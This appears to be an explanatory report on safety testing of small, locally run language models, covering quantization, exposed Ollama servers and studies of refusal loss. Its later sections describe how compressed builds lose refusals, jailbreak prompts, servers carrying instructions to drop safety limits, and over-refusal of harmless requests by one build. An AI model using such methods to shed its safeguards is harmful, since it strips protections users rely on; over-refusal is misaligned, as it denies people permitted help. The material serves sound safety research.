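# Small Language Models Run Locally by Non-Specialist Developers: How Their Safety Is Tested and Assured

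## What small language models are and what changes when they run locally

A small language model is a language model compact enough to run on a laptop, a phone or a single office server. Researchers use different size limits, but roughly 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, is a workable maximum. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (Cersosimo, 2026) compared nine models of between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of local models that check their own answers, put the current limit for a laptop or phone at a few billion.

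Firms, clinics, schools, charities and public bodies now build products on small language models, and many have no staff who work on AI safety. In this report, a non-specialist developer is a person or team that builds or runs an AI application without training or staff in AI safety. Local deployment means running the model on hardware the user controls instead of calling a company's hosted service. This keeps data on site and makes each query cheap, but it also removes the hosting company's checks, so a small team has to find out for itself whether its system is safe.

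### Parameters, open weights and memory

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, using a long series of multiplications and additions. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers the model uses in these calculations. Training adjusts billions of them at a time until the model predicts its training text well. The weights then stay fixed, and the model is essentially a large file of numbers.

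A model has open weights when its maker publishes that file for anyone to download, run and alter. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that these models range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters, and warns that the weights often come without the training data, source code or training methods. A team can therefore have a complete working copy of a model and still know little about how it was made. Licences may also restrict commercial use.

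Memory limits which models an office can use, because the computer has to hold all the weights at once to answer at a tolerable speed. Makers commonly publish weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, so a 3-billion-parameter model takes up about 6 GB, most of the memory of a basic laptop. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up about 1.5 GB and fits on many phones, while a 10-billion-parameter model drops from 20 GB to 5 GB. These figures leave out overheads, mainly the software itself and a working memory that grows with the length of the conversation.

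Quantization means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values but four bits only 16, so the software has to round. It typically divides the parameters into blocks, records a scale for each block, and rounds each parameter to the nearest of 16 levels. Methods place these levels differently, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can hold different numbers. A build is one compressed copy, made with one method at one precision. The rounding can change behaviour that the maker tested at full precision, including refusals.

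Users also often don't know who made the build. Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the main public library of models, reported that independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these individuals and small groups specialise in quantizing, adapting and redistributing other people's models.

### Fine-tuning, and how a model learns to refuse

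Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It used to require powerful hardware, but low-rank adaptation reduced that requirement by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. If one layer's weights form a table *W* with *k* rows and *d* columns, the adapted layer uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* has *k* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. When *k* and *d* are 2,048 and *r* is 16, *W* has about 4.2 million entries, while *B* and *A* together have 65,536, or 1.6% as many.

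Cersosimo used a variant of this method on 4-bit models, limited to one mid-range graphics processor. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, such as whether a message was urgent or which option listed all the email addresses. The best model, a 3-billion-parameter one built for programming, scored 75.67% on the full benchmark before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its score on 108 held-out questions by 26.85 percentage points. The benchmark's 1,085 questions come from 158 stems and a fixed set of templates, so the held-out questions probably resemble the training ones, and familiarity may explain some of the gain. Still, a small team can adapt a model to a narrow job at little expense.

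Makers use the same training methods to teach a model to refuse. After its first training, a model only continues text, so if someone asks it how to make a weapon, it may well continue with instructions. The maker then uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Next, the maker uses preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the other. Eventually the model refuses requests like those in the examples and a fair number of unfamiliar ones.

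The result is a tendency to refuse that is spread through the model's weights, with no separate list of rules behind it. A jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse, works because this tendency has gaps. Training can also cause over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about overdose thresholds. Because the same weights produce both refusals and the model's other behavior, anyone who changes them can weaken the refusals, including a developer who only wanted better customer-service replies.

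### How far local use has spread

Most official figures cover all kinds of AI and do not separate local models from hosted ones, so they give only an upper limit on local use. According to European Commission figures reported in The Brussels Times' *EU SMEs climb in 2025, but AI adoption exposes a stark divide*, 17.0% of small enterprises, 30.4% of medium ones and 55.0% of large ones used AI in 2025. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand* (Zimmermann, 2026), a paper from the German state development bank KfW, found that 20% of small and mid-sized firms in Germany used at least one AI technology.

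A table from Spain's statistics office, INE, shows that 6.6% of firms with 10 to 49 staff used AI, and that 17.45% of those, or a little over 1% of all firms that size, used open-source AI that their own employees had modified. The table is undated but probably some years old, and it counts image recognition and other systems along with language models. ZEW's *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI*, a survey of about 1,500 German firms in March and April 2026, found that companies providing generative AI relied mainly on commercial licences and used open-source applications somewhat less often.

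Technology firms are further along in adopting local models. TechnoMetrica's *U.S. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) covers 516 American technology companies with up to 250 employees. Among firms that use AI, 20% used open-source or local models, compared with 27% of those that develop it, and 22% of respondents worried about a lack of in-house expertise. A dental practice or a primary school presumably has less expertise than a software company and uses local models less.

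SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey, run with Mozilla, in which 79% of 1,494 developers adding AI to their applications used open models. About half of those ran them in production, and the rate hardly varied with firm size. But open models can be very large and can run in someone else's data centre, so the 79% is only an upper limit on local use among these developers.

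Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models*, writes that about 10 million developers a month use Ollama, a program for running open models, and that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have it installed on desktops. Morgan is Ollama's chief executive, and the figures are the company's own. They cover individual developers and very large corporations, so they are almost no help in estimating use by small organisations, and a company that has Ollama installed may never use it in a product. Independent researchers counted 175,000 self-hosted model servers open to the internet.

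On these figures, a sizeable minority of small technology firms use open or local models, compared with a much smaller share of small organisations in other sectors.

### Why small organisations run models locally

Developers surveyed by Mozilla ranked cost and privacy as their top reasons for choosing a model. For a small organisation, privacy is the stronger reason. A clinic, law office or school holds records that it may not freely share, and with a local model no third party receives them. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, listed this among the benefits of open models in a 2024 report. Hosted providers sell contracts that cover sensitive data such as health records, but Alkiek and colleagues point out that these contracts require legal review, an IT team and a budget for each query, which many organisations cannot spare.

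Whether running a model locally saves money depends on how heavily it is used. Alkiek and colleagues give the price of a frontier model, one of the most capable available, as $50 per million output tokens in September 2026. At that price, a tenants' advice charity that drafts 40 letters a day of 500 tokens each would pay a dollar a day for the 20,000 tokens of output, plus a charge for the text it sends in. A new office server would take years to pay for itself at that rate. Heavy use can cost much more. Morgan describes a financial technology firm that spent 60% of its annual budget in the first three months of a contract with a frontier provider. A local model also keeps working when the internet connection fails, which matters in rural clinics and in the field.

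The last reason is control over versions. Hosted providers update and retire models on their own schedule, which can change how an application behaves. A downloaded build stays the same until its owner replaces it. This helps with safety testing because a result obtained on one build remains true of that build. However, the owner gets no improvements without downloading a newer build.

### One request by two routes

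Suppose a caseworker at the tenants' charity pastes in a landlord's letter and asks for a draft reply.

With a hosted service, the charity's application adds its own instructions to the letter and sends everything to the provider along with an account key. The key identifies the customer, whom the provider can suspend. A runtime filter, or guardrail, may then check the text. This software inspects a running model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter lists content filters, blocklists and prompt shields as safeguards of this kind. The model writes its draft, and another filter may check that. Afterwards the provider may keep the exchange for some days and look for patterns of abuse across its customers. Morgan describes some providers that store nothing, others that train on what customers send, and a large grey area between. If a new jailbreak spreads,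 the provider can adjust its filters once and protect every customer.

With a local model, the application sends the letter to a program on the office server, which runs it through the weights and returns a draft, with no other steps. The only protection that came with the download is the safety training in the weights, which quantization and fine-tuning may have altered. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, notes that nobody can recall weights after release. If the maker finds a flaw, it can publish a new version, but the old one keeps running until someone at the charity notices and replaces the file.

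| Function | Hosted service | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse monitoring | Provider watches accounts and can suspend them | Charity must keep logs and read them |
| Input and output filters | Provider usually runs some | Charity must choose, install and tune them |
| Updates | Provider changes the model or filters for everyone | Charity must follow releases, replace the build and test again |
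| Incident response | Provider has staff to investigate and fix | Charity must name a person and plan how to switch the system off |
| Access control | Provider checks a key on every request | Charity must keep the server closed to outsiders |

The developers SlashData surveyed cited deployment, scaling, maintenance and updates among their most common difficulties, and model quality among the least common.

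The charity's loss is mostly limited to protection against deliberate misuse, however. That matters a good deal if the assistant faces the public and much less if six caseworkers use it behind a login. A provider's filters screen for kinds of abuse that many customers have in common. They don't check drafts against housing law, so a draft that gives the tenant the wrong notice period will pass through a hosted service as easily as through a local one.

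### Which harms small size limits

Some harms require a capable model. Finding a new flaw in well-defended software and writing code to exploit it takes expertise, and a model with a few billion parameters gives an attacker little help. Even the best open models trail the best closed ones at this work. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites the International AI Safety Report's estimate that open models are less than a year behind, and small models are much less capable than the best open ones. This protection is temporary because small models keep improving, and it never covered crude misuse such as writing fraudulent emails, which takes no expertise.

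A less capable model gives more wrong advice. Alkiek and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5 4B, on multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When it answered directly, it got 78.8% right and took about 10 seconds a question. When it reasoned first, it got 86.2% right but took 81 seconds, on a data-centre processor far faster than a laptop. A clinician who wanted the quicker answers would therefore get about one in five wrong, compared with one in seven if they waited for the model to reason. Real consultations are messier than exam questions and don't come with a list of options to choose from.

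HARISSA, the method the paper proposes, uses small classifiers that read the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is correct. The system reasons at length only when the quick answer looks wrong, and it can withhold a doubtful answer and pass the question to a person. When it answered every question, it scored 85.7% in 33 seconds. But it requires fine-tuning the model on graded answers from the task, which few non-specialist teams could do today. Any team could use a cruder method, a fixed rule that always sends certain questions to a person.

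Even a very weak model can leak records. If the charity's application gives it the wrong client's file, it can copy out the address. Running the model locally avoids sending records to an outside company, but one client's details can still end up in another's letter, and someone can still leave a server open.

Tool calling lets a model trigger other software, such as a search, a database query or an email, so the model can also take mistaken actions. For example, it can misread a request and send a letter to the landlord instead of the tenant. The usual safeguard is to ask a person to approve each action. This is weaker than it looks because users approve AI agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time, according to Mozilla.

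### What testing means here

Safety assurance means gathering and judging evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A model that is safe enough to summarise meeting minutes may be unfit to advise on eviction. Cersosimo recommends deploying a small model only where an audit has shown it to be competent.

A safety evaluation provides part of the evidence by testing whether a model or an application behaves harmfully under set conditions, which include the prompts, build, settings and rule for grading answers. Perhaps the most familiar measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so testers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Judge models make mistakes, so a reported score depends on the judge as well as the model being tested.

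Most published evaluations test the model alone. Application-level testing covers the whole product, including its instructions, documents, filters and tools. It is the only way to catch several of the harms above, because a model on its own has no client files to leak and no mailbox to send from. For the tenants' charity, an application-level test might run forty old letters through the finished system, on the exact build the charity intends to use. Someone who knows housing law would then check the notice periods, look for other clients' details in the drafts, and see whether any email went out without approval.

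## 175,000 self-hosted model servers open to the internet

By default, Ollama makes a model available only on the computer it runs on, but many people change that setting. *Silent Brothers*, a survey that the security company SentinelOne ran with the internet-scanning firm Censys, found 175,108 computers in 130 countries where Ollama was reachable from the open internet.

The survey lasted 293 days and produced 7.23 million observations, each a sighting of one host (a computer at an internet address). About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. Another 63,000 or so (36%) appeared only once. Some of those were probably short experiments, and others may have been home machines whose address had changed, which a scan would count twice. The 23,000 figure is therefore a better estimate than the 175,000 total of how many servers stayed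 open for long periods.

### How one setting opens a private server

By default, Ollama listens for requests only at 127.0.0.1, the computer's internal address, which programs on other machines cannot reach. If the owner changes this to 0.0.0.0, Ollama accepts requests on every address the computer has. It requires no password in either case, so anyone who can reach it can list the models, use them, and often add or delete them.

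People usually have an innocent reason for the change. At the tenants' charity, six caseworkers need to reach the model on the office server from their own desks, and the default setting prevents that, so someone looks up the problem and changes the address. An ordinary office router will probably still keep outsiders out. On a rented cloud server with a public address, the same change opens the model to the internet unless a firewall blocks access.

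*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a second route. Many people install Ollama through Docker, a program that packages software with everything it needs to run. Ollama's Docker example makes the service reachable from other machines, and Docker traffic bypasses a common Linux firewall, so an owner who blocks the port there may wrongly believe it is closed. Docker may also explain why *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) and *Bleeding Llama* (Cyera, 2026) describe Ollama as open by default, contradicting SentinelOne and Ollama's documentation.

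### What the hosts ran

The hosts sat on 4,032 separate networks but ran much the same models. Meta's Llama family was the most common, followed by Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, whether SentinelOne ranked them by hosts, observations or days online. Models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, on 26% of hosts, with the 1–3 billion and 4–7 billion bands close behind. Of the quantizations observed, 72% were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit. A single 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of hosts, so if its rounding weakens refusals, many machines are affected.

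Over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling. SentinelOne rates tool calling over an open connection with no login as the most severe risk in the survey, because an outsider might get the model to take actions or reveal an organisation's documents. The 48% figure probably overstates how many hosts would allow either, because Ollama advertises tool calling when the model it holds supports it. Access to a mailbox or document store would come from a separate application, which the scan did not examine and which may not exist.

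The survey also found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions telling the model to drop its safety limits. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), the researchers could read the instructions of roughly a quarter of the models they saw and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity.

### Why the counts differ

Other researchers have published much lower totals. Cisco, the network equipment maker, found about 1,100 servers, and LeakIX reported 12,000 in *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*. Cornelißen reports a count by the security company Rapid7 that is lower than LeakIX's.

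| Source | Ollama servers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyera | about 300,000 | Servers on the public internet, May 2026 |
| SentinelOne | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once in 293 days |
| Hou and colleagues | 155,423 | Entries in the search engine FOFA, April 2025 |
| LeakIX | 12,269 | Servers open without a login at the time of writing |
| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | 7,675 | Open servers on 10 November 2026 |
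| Cisco | 1,139 | Servers found through the search engine Shodan |

Much of the gap comes from the different counting periods. SentinelOne counted every host that appeared over nearly ten months, while LeakIX and Rapid7 counted those open at roughly one moment. A server that was open for one day would be included in SentinelOne's count but almost certainly missing from the other two.

Cisco searched Shodan's existing index for Ollama on its usual port rather than scanning the internet itself, so it missed any server that Shodan had not catalogued or that used another port. Hou and colleagues used a different index. They queried a sample of 384 servers from it, and 80% answered at least one request without a login.

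Cyera's figure is hard to reconcile with a later one from Censys. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Censys found 267,915 internet addresses exposing any of 44 AI-related products. One workflow program, n8n, accounted for 113,926 of them, which leaves about 154,000 for the other 43 products, presumably including Ollama. The total for all 44 had grown by 63% in nine months.

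The scans seldom reveal who the operators are, although Cisco found some customised models whose names identified the host. LeakIX describes the servers it found as cloud deployments rather than hobbyists' machines, whereas SentinelOne placed 56% of hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. Both may be right, because cloud servers stay on and are therefore more likely to appear in a snapshot. But an address on a broadband network could belong to a student, a dentist or a charity, and SentinelOne could not classify 16% to 19% of hosts.

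A scan also can't show whether anyone relies on a server. Cisco sent a trivial test question to each of the 1,139 servers in its scan, and only 214 had a live model that answered. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 57% of servers responded to requests for text. Even a server that answers may be a forgotten experiment or a decoy that security researchers set up to attract intruders.

The largest gap in the data is the number of well-run private servers, because a scan finds only open ones. Ollama reports 10 million monthly developers. If each of the 175,108 hosts belonged to a different developer, their owners would make up under 2% of that total, and the owners of the 23,000 persistent hosts about 0.2%. These percentages are very rough because servers and developers don't match one to one, but they suggest that most people who run models locally never expose them to the internet.

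### What happens to an open server

Outsiders find open servers within hours. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that the company Vectoral put online in late October 2026. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and within a week between 700 and 1,000 different addresses were contacting the decoys each day. About three quarters of all requests were checks for which models or versions were present, and only about 6% of addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything.

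Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 54.8% of the 7,675 servers it examined, mainly in the names of models that strangers had added. Cornelißen points out that even the entries aimed at password files do not prove that anyone obtained those files.

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) gives a more detailed example. In June 2026, the security company Sysdig watched someone use an open Ollama server as free computing power for an automated hacking tool. Every target was a private system used for practice, and Clark leaves open whether the tool had a legitimate purpose. Several of the models it requested had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so its developer evidently thought small models were worth trying for at least some steps. Clark writes that the owner of such a server would notice a busier machine and an open port, but not what the stranger was doing.

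### Governance inversion, or ordinary misconfiguration?

SentinelOne argues that open models reverse the usual arrangement of responsibility, a change it calls a "governance inversion". One company controls a hosted service, whereas responsibility for open models is spread across thousands of people with servers in homes and offices, who all depend on a few model families from a few laboratories. The laboratories' choices shape what everyone runs, but the laboratories cannot see or stop any particular use. A flaw in a popular model or format could affect a large share of the servers at once.

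SentinelOne therefore wants model makers to keep monitoring after release, and wants better ways to report flaws and coordinate a response. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance said in the Reuters report that laboratories are not responsible for every misuse but should anticipate foreseeable harms, document risks and supply tools to reduce them.

These servers are badly configured, a problem administrators have known how to fix for decades. The owner should leave Ollama on its private address or, if other people need it, put it behind a private network or a login. Cornelißen suggests checking the result by requesting the server's model list from a different network, such as a phone's mobile connection. The check takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of AI, but a failed request doesn't prove that every route is closed.

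The history of MongoDB supports the reply. LeakIX says the database program once accepted outside connections without a password, and that in January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 databases and demanded ransoms. MongoDB later changed its defaults. Pogorelec's report shows that untraceable owners are also an old problem, since about 70% of exposed industrial control systems sit on consumer and mobile networks, where registration records list the carrier and not the operator.

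The best evidence about why servers are left open comes from comparing programs. Hou and colleagues got answers without a login from 80% of sampled Ollama servers, but from only 2 of 381 servers running Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often install alongside Ollama. Some of that difference may reflect which parts of each program face the internet, but it still suggests that the software's design matters more than its users' diligence.

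It also points to the maker of the serving software, which the governance inversion leaves out. This company sits between the model makers and the scattered operators, and could protect most of the operators with one change. Users have asked Ollama for a built-in login since October 2023, according to LeakIX, and contributors have submitted working code. Ollama has declined, saying that it wants to concentrate on running models and that owners can add a login with other software. Leaving the login to owners is reasonable when they are professional administrators but is a poor arrangement for a school.

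The reply is therefore right about exposure. Open-source software also commonly has scattered operators who depend on a few suppliers, so "inversion" makes the pattern sound newer than it is. SentinelOne's argument is stronger on the models' own behaviour. A firewall limits who can query a model but doesn't change its answers, so a clinic whose server is closed to outsiders can still get a wrong dose from it. A software maker can usually repair a faulty line of code, but a model maker has to retrain the model. SentinelOne gives no example of a model flaw spreading from a supplier to operators, so that part of its argument remains a prediction.

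### A flaw and its slow repair

The Ollama flaw CVE-2026-7482 (its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) shows how a repair can lag even when the software maker has one ready. Cyera, which discovered the flaw, reports that anyone who could reach an unpatched server could extract parts of its working memory without a password. That memory could hold users' prompts, the application's instructions and the keys to other services, and on the charity's server it might include a tenant's letter.

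Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February 2026, and Ollama shared a proposed fix on 25 February. The public entry appeared on 1 May, more than nine weeks later. Much of the delay arose because the organisation Cyera first asked for an entry had not resolved the request after almost two months. Cyera had warned Ollama in February that users would not know the update was urgent unless it was labelled as a security patch. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version before 0.17.1 as affected.

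Cyera doesn't report how many owners have since updated, but an older flaw gives some idea. Of the 12,269 servers LeakIX found, roughly 1,000 (8%) were still running versions open to a serious vulnerability from 2024. Most owners had either updated or installed Ollama later. The rest of the servers may well be abandoned machines that nobody will update.

Publicity seems to prompt operators to upgrade. Pogorelec reports that the median monthly upgrade rate for exposed servers running Cleo, a file-transfer product, was 1.9% until the US government added two critical flaws to its list of actively exploited bugs and a ransomware gang claimed attacks. By January 2025, 63% of the Cleo servers that reappeared in the scans were running a newer version. Small organisations without security staff are probably the least likely to hear such a warning.

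### Few recorded incidents

Public databases record very few harms from locally run small models. The AI Incident Database's *LLaMA* page, which covers the most common model family on the exposed hosts, lists four incidents. One concerns pirated books in training data, one concerns a surveillance tool that investigators believed was built on Llama, and one concerns software packages that several models made up. Only the fourth, *Incident 1020*, involves exposed self-run servers. It is based on UpGuard's work. *Analyzing llama.cpp Servers for Prompt Leaks* (2025) found that misconfigured servers running llama.cpp, another program for running models locally, were revealing their users' prompts, including sexual role-play about fictional children.

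The number also depends on what counts as an incident. In an AI-written classification, the OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) counts the SentinelOne survey itself as an incident, while acknowledging that the survey describes no single event.

This short list is weak evidence of safety, because the databases depend on someone noticing a harm and publicising it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, treats the entries mainly as collections of media reports and notes that very few contain an official response from the organisations involved. Journalists rarely write about a wrong notice period in a letter from a small charity. A clinic that leaked records would probably report a data breach to its regulator without mentioning the model. The database also lists some incidents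 under *Unknown large language model*, and some of those models may have been local.

Small operators would also struggle to notice harm themselves. According to LeakIX, Ollama does not log requests by default, so unless the charity has set up logging, it would have no record of a stranger's requests to its server or the model's answers to a caseworker.

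## Safety tests on compressed copies of models

Model makers normally test the original weights, but people who run models locally mostly use compressed builds. One type, Q4_K_M, was on nearly half of the exposed servers. Several researchers compared compressed builds with their originals in 2026, and their results seem to conflict at first. Some builds lost most of their refusals, some hardly changed, and a few complied with fewer harmful requests than the originals did.

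### How a fluent model can lose refusals

People who compress a model usually check the result with perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. If the model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, perplexity is exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + …)/*N*), and a lower figure is better. Because perplexity averages over thousands of tokens, a change that matters for only a few tokens barely affects it.

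The first few words of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses. Suppose a model gives a 52% chance to a word that opens a refusal and 48% to a word that opens an answer. If the software always picks the more likely word, shifting three percentage points from the first word to the second turns the refusal into an answer, while the model's grammar and knowledge stay much the same.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, suggest why compression can weaken a model's refusals with little effect on its perplexity. At each step the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, or vector, and only a few directions in the vector space carry the signal to refuse. If that signal has 1% of the average strength, rounding noise is 100 times as large relative to it as relative to the average signal. In one of their tests, Mistral-7B complied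 with 15.2% of the requests it had refused before compression, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. They compressed the model's working memory of the conversation and not its weights, so this is indirect evidence about compressed copies of models.

### GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ

Ollama and llama.cpp use the GGUF file format, which can store a model at precisions from Q8_0 through Q6_K, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M and Q3_K_S down to Q2_K. The digit is the approximate number of bits per weight. Q4_K_M averages nearly 5 bits because it keeps some parts of the model at higher precision and also stores block scales.

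AWQ and GPTQ builds usually run on graphics processors with other software, and both methods use sample text to guide rounding. AWQ runs the sample through the model to find which weights handle the largest values. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down to match, which reduces the rounding error where it would do the most damage. GPTQ rounds each layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. The sample is typically ordinary prose, such as Wikipedia articles, with few harmful requests or refusals, so it provides little information about which weights a refusal depends on.

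### Builds that keep their quality and lose refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a team can skip safety tests on a compressed model when its quality seems fine. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters. Each combination answered up to 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts.

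Kadadekar labelled a build "hidden-danger" if its quality was no more than 2 percentage points below the original's and its refusal rate had fallen by at least 10 points. Nine builds met both criteria, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Both 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B also refused many fewer requests, but their quality fell by about 13 points, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

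Llama-3.2-1B compressed with GPTQ is the most extreme case. Its BERTScore, a quality measure that compares the meaning of a model's text with that of a reference answer, rose by 8.49 points, while its refusal rate fell by 68.18 points. Figures in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), the project report on the same 51 combinations, imply that the refusal rate fell from about 94% to 25%. A team that checked only BERTScore would have concluded that compression had improved the model.

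The fall is probably smaller than 68 points. That figure comes from software that searches replies for typical refusal phrases, and the judge model's scores changed by no more than 51.36 points for any GPTQ build. Banterhearts also reports that the originals ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in a different program. Rounding rarely makes a model much better, so a gain of more than 8 points suggests that the change of program affected the answers, perhaps through the way it formatted prompts. The change of program could also explain some of the lost refusals.

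The table shows how refusal rates changed in the three 4-bit formats, in percentage points and counted by keyword.

| Model | Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.18 | −61.82 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.00 | −22.73 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.36 | −15.91 | −12.27 |
| Phi-2 | −3.64 | no build | −55.45 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −4.09 | −24.55 | −47.73 |

Keyword counts can be badly wrong. They put refusals at 22.3% of the replies from Mistral-7B's Q4_K_M build, compared with 92.7% by the judge model's count, because Mistral-7B's refusals are worded unusually. By keyword count, Llama-3.2-3B's Q4_K_M build lost 10.00 points with almost no loss of quality. This meets the hidden-danger rule as worded, but Kadadekar leaves the build off the list. The omission is probably right in substance, because the build refused every harmful request by the judge's count. The two GGUF builds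 on the list, at 2 and 3 bits, each lost only 3.64 points by that count.

The best-supported result is a smaller drop. Llama-3.2-3B compressed with AWQ lost 22.73 points under both counting methods, while its quality fell by 0.83. The choice of counting method therefore can't explain the drop, though the difference in software still could. A second judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 answers.

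No single quality measure could have served as a warning. Kadadekar compared 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, and in every pairing the two rose and fell together in some models but moved in opposite directions in others. Changes in the wording of refusals were more informative. Builds that refused less often also tended to lose their stock opening phrase, and a score based on these wording changes flagged all ten of the worst builds (the nine and one near miss). But Kadadekar tuned the score on the same builds, and a team that has already collected replies to harmful requests can read them instead of computing the score.

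### A paired test with a control for chance

Compression also changes many individual answers without making a model more or less cautious overall. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) separated changes in individual answers from shifts in overall caution in the chat models Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya gave each original model and its compressed build the same prompts and counted the changes in each direction. As a control, Kaya made an 8-bit build of each model, which predicted text almost exactly as well as the original.

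When Kaya ran an original model twice with random sampling switched off, it produced identical text. The 8-bit builds worded most replies differently, and in one set of tests the judge model's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes nearly cancelled out, so no model's overall rate moved by more than 1.2 points. A changed answer to one prompt is therefore almost no evidence that a build is less safe.

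Kaya's default 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with about 35% of 400 jailbreak prompts, 10.3 points below the original model's 45%. Of the 67 prompts on which the verdict changed, only the original complied with 54 and only the 4-bit build complied with 13. If rounding were equally likely to change a verdict in either direction, a split this uneven would occur less than once in two million trials. The 8-bit build's rate fell by 1.3 points, which is well within chance.

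Part of the 4-bit build's extra caution was over-refusal, and it had not become better at recognising harm. In an exploratory test, it refused 15.2% of 210 harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, while the original model refused 9.5%.

Qwen2.5-3B shifted towards compliance, but only in a more artificial setting designed to make refusing harder. The judge model counted harmful answers to 24.2% of 562 requests for the 4-bit build, compared with 18.0% for the original. Kaya also labelled a sample of replies by hand, without knowing which build had written each one, and estimated a rise of 19.4 points, with a plausible range of 6 to 33. Much of the disagreement arose because Kaya cut replies off at 128 tokens. The judge tended to pass replies that ended before the harmful content appeared, while Kaya counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to supply that content. Qwen3-4B showed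 no significant shift in either setting.

### Why the particular rounding error matters

Llama-3.2-3B might have become more cautious because its weights were disturbed at all, or because of exactly how each weight was rounded. Kaya tested this by replacing the rounding errors with artificial ones of the same size. One version reversed every error, so a weight of 0.37 that rounds to 0.40, an error of +0.03, would instead become 0.34. Three versions shuffled the errors among neighbouring weights, and three more replaced them with random numbers of the same overall size.

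The real error changed Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by −10.3 points. Halving the error gave −5.8, doubling it gave −17.8, and reversing it gave +3.7. The six versions with shuffled or random errors gave changes from −7.3 to +6.5, with an average of −1.1. Qwen2.5-3B showed the same pattern in the opposite direction, with +6.2 for the real error and an average of +0.4 for the six versions. If the models were reacting only to being disturbed, errors of equal size should have changed compliance in the same direction.

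The evidence is less clear for Llama-3.2-3B than for Qwen2.5-3B. The three shuffled versions of Llama averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real effect, so part of its shift may come from disturbance in general. Six versions also give only a rough average, and neither reversed result is statistically significant on its own. But in both models, the real error clearly had a larger effect than the artificial ones.

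A fluency check is not enough to detect changes in a model's safety behavior. The half-size error raised Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity by about 0.5%, which few people would notice, but it lowered the model's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 percentage points.

### Why the studies disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama-3.2-3B quantized with AWQ and GPTQ, and got very different results. Kadadekar found that each build's refusal rate fell by more than 20 points. Kaya found that compliance rose by an insignificant 1.0 point in the AWQ build and fell by 5.2 points in the GPTQ build.

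The two researchers used different software to make builds with the same labels, and tested them on different prompts. Kaya's results show that the particular rounding error can determine the direction of a shift. Kaya also compared each build with an original running in the same program, which Kadadekar did not do for AWQ and GPTQ. Kaya's method better isolates the effect of rounding, while Kadadekar covers more models and shows that a model in a downloadable format can refuse much less often than the original, whatever the cause.

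A third study also suggests that compression can make a model either more or less safe. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models and found that 4-bit AWQ left the share of successful attacks unchanged or lower in seven. In SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards before compression, the share rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

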